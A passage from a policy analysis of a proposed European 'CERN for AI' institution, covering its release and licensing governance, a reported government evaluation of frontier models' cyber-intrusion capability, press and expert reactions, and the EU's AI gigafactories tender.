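The Scaling and Deployment Board would make a recommendation on each model, and the Member Representative Board would approve "significant" releases. CFG doesn't define "significant", so the leadership might be able to publish smaller models without a vote. That could be a problem if a dangerous ability was discovered later, since nobody can recall published weights. The blueprint also has no access level for a model too dangerous to offer to any customer, and no procedure for publishing an older model once equally capable ones are freely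 available elsewhere.

Licensing is the weakest part of the access scheme. Every company with a licence would hold a copy of a model that CFG considers too dangerous to publish, and a thief would need to break into only one of them. CFG wants at least SL3 protection for weights in its own upper tier, but doesn't say that licensees must meet the same standard. If they had to, few start-ups could afford a licence.

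### Open release and licensing income

The institution would earn little from models it gave away. Licences would bring in money for research, and CFG expects that the institution's own service might earn more than the research programmes cost. The institution would therefore have a financial reason to judge its models too dangerous to publish. The governments that approved releases would have the same incentive if they received a share of the profits.

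This might make the institution more cautious, but for the wrong reason. European start-ups would lose access to models that were safe to publish, even though CFG's main argument for open release is that it would help them. The pressure would be greatest after three years, when the initial funding ran out. Companies that had paid for a programme would probably also object if the institution gave the results to their competitors.

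Safety decisions would be more credible if the money from licences and customers went into a fund that neither the leadership nor the member governments could spend freely. CFG could also propose that the Scaling and Deployment Board publish its reasons whenever it advises against open release.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher proposes a model to find and repair security flaws in hospital software. The Director of Research takes her on for the three-month trial and appoints a panel of experts. Together they agree on a budget, a test set of known flaws and a checkpoint after one year. The panel recommends the programme, and the leadership approves it.

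Finding flaws is a dual-use capability, so the leadership puts the programme in the upper tier with an in-house team. At the checkpoint, the model repairs most of the flaws in the test set. It also breaks into a copy of a hospital network without help, so the Safety and Security Framework rules out open release.

The Scaling and Deployment Board prefers to keep the weights and give approved hospitals access through the institution's own service, because a stolen copy would be just as useful to attackers. It could instead recommend licensing the weights to five security companies, which would reach more hospitals quickly.

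The Member Representative Board then votes on the service. In this example, approval requires two-thirds of the weighted votes. Countries with 40% of the votes are home to companies that want a licence, so they vote against the service, and it fails with 60%. Licensing would fail too, so nobody benefits from the model until some of the countries give way. After two months of negotiation, the companies get contracts to install the repairs, enough countries change their votes, and the service opens to approved hospitals.

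CFG's design allows this outcome. It specifies neither the size of the majority nor what happens if no option reaches it.

### Where would a 2026 model fall?

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The simulation was easier than some real attacks, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

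The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary customers could do. They are more relevant to open release and licensing, because anyone with a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps the weights can leave the safeguards on and block customers who misuse the model.

OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cyber capability, which would put it in CFG's upper tier. That model failed every attempt on the same network. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", one level higher. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

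If CFG's institution trained a model this capable, it could not release it openly. Licensing would also be hard to justify, since a single theft could give attackers the model without its safeguards. The only remaining option would be the institution's own service, which CFG expected to need only in rare cases. To compete with the best models of 2026, the institution would need a product team from its first major release and have to use some of its research chips to serve customers.

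## How policymakers and commentators responded

CFG's first report got friendly press coverage, but few people outside CFG have publicly examined the proposal's design. Most of the published criticism concerns the European Commission, which has also compared a different project to CERN. Under that project, private companies will run up to seven large data centres and rent out computing power.

### Press coverage and CFG's campaign

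The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024) appeared the day CFG published its report. It listed the nine features CFG recommended and quoted Pataki, who thought the institution "might be the last chance for the EU to catch up". The only person it quoted from outside CFG was von der Leyen. *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, by SwissCore, Switzerland's research office in Brussels, also summarised the report without criticising it. It noted that CFG's plan was much more centralised than the institute the Commission's scientific advisers had proposed.

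In September 2024, CFG's Reddel and Pataki appealed to two incoming Commission vice-presidents, Stéphane Séjourné and Henna Virkkunen, to support the idea. Reddel and Pataki called their plan an order of magnitude more ambitious than EuroHPC's AI Factories, which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers, and said it could win the EU a "multi-trillion euro market share". A month later they projected that the whole world market would be worth trillions of euros, so the EU would need a very large part of it to reach that share.

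In *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, an op-ed in The Parliament Magazine on 23 October, Reddel and Pataki (2024) argued that no single European company or country could afford enough chips. They compared their plan to the smartphone, which Apple built from technologies that governments had funded, such as GPS and the internet. The comparison is a good argument for public research but a weaker one for a public institution that sells its own models, because Apple, rather than a government, made and sold the phones.

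CFG also took its case to people in Brussels. Its senior fellow Aaron Maniam discussed the idea on Friends of Europe's podcast *A “watershed” moment*. Participants in a Euractiv workshop discussed how to fund and govern von der Leyen's European AI Research Council, and CFG held an invitation-only lunch for policy professionals from government, industry, universities and civil society. CFG had access to the right people, but it doesn't say in its accounts of these events whether anyone changed their mind.

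### Eva Maydell and the lack of an official response

Petropoulos and colleagues thank Pataki's former boss Eva Maydell, an MEP from the centre-right European People's Party, for her input on the 2025 blueprint. She is the only serving politician among the 14 people they thank, who also include Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind. These acknowledgements are not evidence that Maydell or Google DeepMind supports the plan.

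No MEP, commissioner or national government appears to have taken a public position on CFG's design. Von der Leyen's remarks about a CERN for AI concern the Commission's own plans.

### A complaint about credentials

In a blog post, Konrad Seifert defended CFG against a complaint about academic credentials, which he linked to Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI. The complaint seems to have been that CFG's authors were not "core AI people". Seifert's post gives only one side, and Walsh may have had other objections.

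Seifert replies that the original CERN owed less to prestige than to hard work and political skill. Louis de Broglie, a Nobel laureate, lent his name to the proposal in 1949, but Edoardo Amaldi, a less famous Italian physicist, did most of the work to win over governments. Amaldi is an odd example, though, because he had credentials of his own, having worked with Enrico Fermi and turned down a professorship in Chicago.

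The complaint is still a weak objection to the plan. Much of CFG's work concerns budgets, boards and legal forms, where experience in a ministry or parliament helps. Technical expertise matters more in judging whether the neglected research approaches could succeed, but CFG would leave the choice of programmes to the institution's leaders.

### The gigafactory announcement

In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, von der Leyen announced that the EU would help build AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training advanced models. She described the partnership behind them as "akin to" CERN. Hogan (2025), in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, reported that the partnership would get €20 billion in EU funding, as part of a €200 billion public and private investment in AI.

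Supporters of different plans welcomed the Commission's gigafactories announcement as a step in their direction. Reddel said CFG had long considered such a move necessary. Nebojša Nakićenović, one of the Commission's scientific advisers, found it consistent with the advisers' proposal for a distributed institute. Ljubiša Bojić, lead author of another framework for a CERN for AI, said it matched the direction he and his colleagues had advocated. They could all agree because the Commission had said so little about how the gigafactories would work. Reddel asked where they would be and how they would be run.

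Other experts told Hogan they had doubts about the Commission's plan, some of which also apply to CFG's. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the point of CERN was international collaboration in basic science, not "bigger and bigger facilities". Jones wanted Europe to lead in using AI responsibly rather than race to train ever larger models. CFG's research programmes would look for different ways to build AI, but CFG also wants enough chips to match the leading American companies, so Jones's criticism still has some force.

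Kimmo Koski, head of the Finnish computing centre CSC, thought the EU should make better use of EuroHPC instead of starting again. Petropoulos and colleagues had already argued that the AI Factories were too small and scattered for frontier AI. They also said that the programme had no targeted research strategy and that its governance did not suit increasingly autonomous systems. More money could make the factories bigger, but it could not fix the lack of strategy or the governance.

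Matteo Cinelli, a computer scientist in Rome, feared "slow, centralised institutions with limited access". CFG's upper security tier would deliberately limit access. CFG hopes to keep the institution fast by giving programme directors wide freedom, but member governments would still have to vote on major decisions about scaling and release.

None of these critics discussed CFG's proposed budget or its plan to keep dangerous models closed. Both are easy to dispute, but there seems to have been little public debate about either.

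### From 76 proposals to a delayed tender

On 9 April 2025 the Commission adopted the AI Continent Action Plan, which combined the gigafactories with a European AI Research Council and measures to encourage AI use. At one stage, draft slides from EuroHPC JU allowed for up to five gigafactories. According to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025), companies and other bidders proposed 60 sites in 16 countries. But these were expressions of interest, which are much easier to submit than financed bids.

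The EU changed EuroHPC's rules in January 2026 to let it support the gigafactories, and EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), industry-led consortia will build and run up to seven sites, which should start operating within 18 months of selection.

According to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, up to four medium-sized gigafactories would each start with at least 25,000 advanced chips and grow to at least 75,000. Up to three large ones would each start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. All seven together would have at least 220,000 chips at first and 600,000 later. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) counts chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

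CFG's 200,000 superchips contain 400,000 newer chips, each roughly twice as powerful as an H100, so its campuses would have the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s. That is more than the minimum for all seven gigafactories at full size. If CFG built five campuses, each would have the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s, compared with the minimum of 100,000 for a large gigafactory.

The Commission hopes for more than €30 billion of investment, a sum similar to CFG's budget, but at least €20 billion of it would be private. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, puts the EU's contribution at up to €500 million for each medium-sized site and €1 billion for each large one. That makes €5 billion for all seven sites, which member states would match. Only €1 billion of the EU's share comes from its current budget, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s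 AI Gigafactories* (2026). The other €4 billion depends on the next budget, which starts in 2028. Even if the EU pays the full €5 billion, that will be a quarter of the €20 billion that Hogan reported in 2025.

The tender soon fell behind schedule. In October the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is only weak evidence that companies had lost interest, since bidders often wait until the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, explaining in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that governments need more time to approve their share of the money. It kept the December deadline for the large sites.

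EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in 2027, so no gigafactory had a contract in early December 2026. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for opening. The medium-sized sites will probably miss that target, because they will open in late 2028 if EuroHPC selects them in spring 2027 and they take the full 18 months. Reddel and Pataki had warned in 2024 that late infrastructure was a chronic problem in the EU.

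### CFG's design and the gigafactories compared

The gigafactories are much closer to a shared computing centre than to the institution CFG proposed. The security and access rules below come from EuroHPC's briefing in June 2026, which was not legally binding.

| | CFG's institution | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One research hub and one to five computing campuses | Up to seven, in at least seven countries |
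| Money | €30–35bn over three years, from the EU, governments and companies | Up to €10bn public and at least €20bn private |
| Control | Member governments | Industry-led consortia, with a public oversight body |
| Training models | Trains and owns its models | Provides computing power for customers to train theirs |
| Security | At least SL3 for weights in the upper tier | Enhanced security for critical applications |
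| Access | Open release, licences or API access, depending on a model's risk | Users from like-minded countries; EuroHPC must approve high-risk exceptions |

CFG's access rules would govern who gets a model after training, based on what the model can do, whereas EuroHPC's govern who may use the computers. A European company could pass EuroHPC's checks, train a dangerous model and publish the weights, unless other rules stopped it.

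The EU and member states will support the gigafactories by promising to buy computing time rather than by paying for construction directly. The EU can buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must buy at least as much. The consortia must raise the money for construction and find customers for the remaining capacity.

Open Future, a think tank that works on public digital infrastructure, points out that the gigafactory tender lets large American cloud companies become major customers and run services on their part of a gigafactory without meeting all the sovereignty conditions. The EU would then depend on the same companies whose dominance it wants to reduce. Bidders with a few large customers must present a plan to attract more customers from Europe, but it is unclear whether there will be enough demand.

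CFG's institution would avoid part of this problem by using most of its chips for its own research, but its funders would take on more of the risk. If a gigafactory fails to find customers, its private investors should bear much of the loss, whereas CFG's institution would have paid for its chips whether or not its research succeeded.

### CFG's hopes for RAISE

The Action Plan also announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), an initiative to support AI in scientific research. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations called RAISE promising and said it could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. The Centre described the gigafactories as a strong hardware foundation that still needed researchers.

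CFG wanted RAISE to be independent of the Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking, so that it could pay competitive salaries. It also wanted RAISE to follow the blueprint's two research tracks and develop trustworthy general-purpose models. RAISE would at first spend a substantial part of its resources on making AI trustworthy, and later shift towards applications. CFG suggested starting in the smaller AI Factories and on rented computers, without waiting for the gigafactories.

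CFG wanted to turn RAISE, a programme for science, into most of the institution it had already proposed. This was a sensible way to use an opening in EU policy, but a scientist who wants help with protein data does not need RAISE to train a frontier model. Helping scientists and training frontier models would compete for staff and chips.

CFG hoped that RAISE would become the main user of the gigafactories' public share. That share may be too small for its purpose. If the EU got computing time in proportion to its maximum contribution, it would have 17% of the total, or about 37,000 H100 equivalents in the first phase, spread over seven sites. Member states would control their own share, according to EuroHPC JU, and France already plans to use its €100 million worth for public administration, including research and hospitals. RAISE could train a large model only if it were allowed to use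 most of a gigafactory site for a limited time.

### Other supporters of a CERN for AI

Some of the Commission's strongest critics also want a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, of the research network CAIRNE, accuse it of "playing with words". In a viewpoint for Science Business, they describe the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers and the Commission's AI for Science initiative as largely a bundle of research grants. If they are right about the grants, the Commission has not followed CFG's advice to create a central hub with its own staff.

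CFG's plan would meet only some of the conditions set by Hoos and Irgens, who do not discuss CFG. They want a treaty between governments, decades of purely public funding, and both a scientist and a politician from each country on the governing body. CFG prefers a body under EU law, and its plan allows funding from companies and puts only politicians on the main board. The plan comes closest to their model in bringing researchers together in one place.

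The main argument for CFG's choice of legal form is speed. Seifert counts almost four and a half years from the first public proposal for CERN to a fully ratified treaty. But an existing EU body is not necessarily fast either. EuroHPC had existed for years when von der Leyen announced the gigafactories, and they will still take more than three years to open.

### Did CFG influence the EU?

CFG called for much larger computing sites in September 2024, five months before the Commission announced them. CFG had also discussed the idea with policy professionals and received comments from an MEP, so some influence is plausible.

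But there are other good explanations. Von der Leyen's own promise and Draghi's report supported a similar approach, and OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate three weeks before the Paris summit. The shared comparison with CERN proves very little because it predated CFG's report.

CFG's more distinctive ideas would be better evidence of its influence, but they are mostly missing from the gigafactories. The EU has not given these sites a research agenda, models of their own or a board that decides on releases. CFG may have strengthened the case for larger sites, but it did not persuade the EU to build the institution it proposed. A Commission document crediting CFG with a particular decision would be stronger evidence, but none seems to be public.
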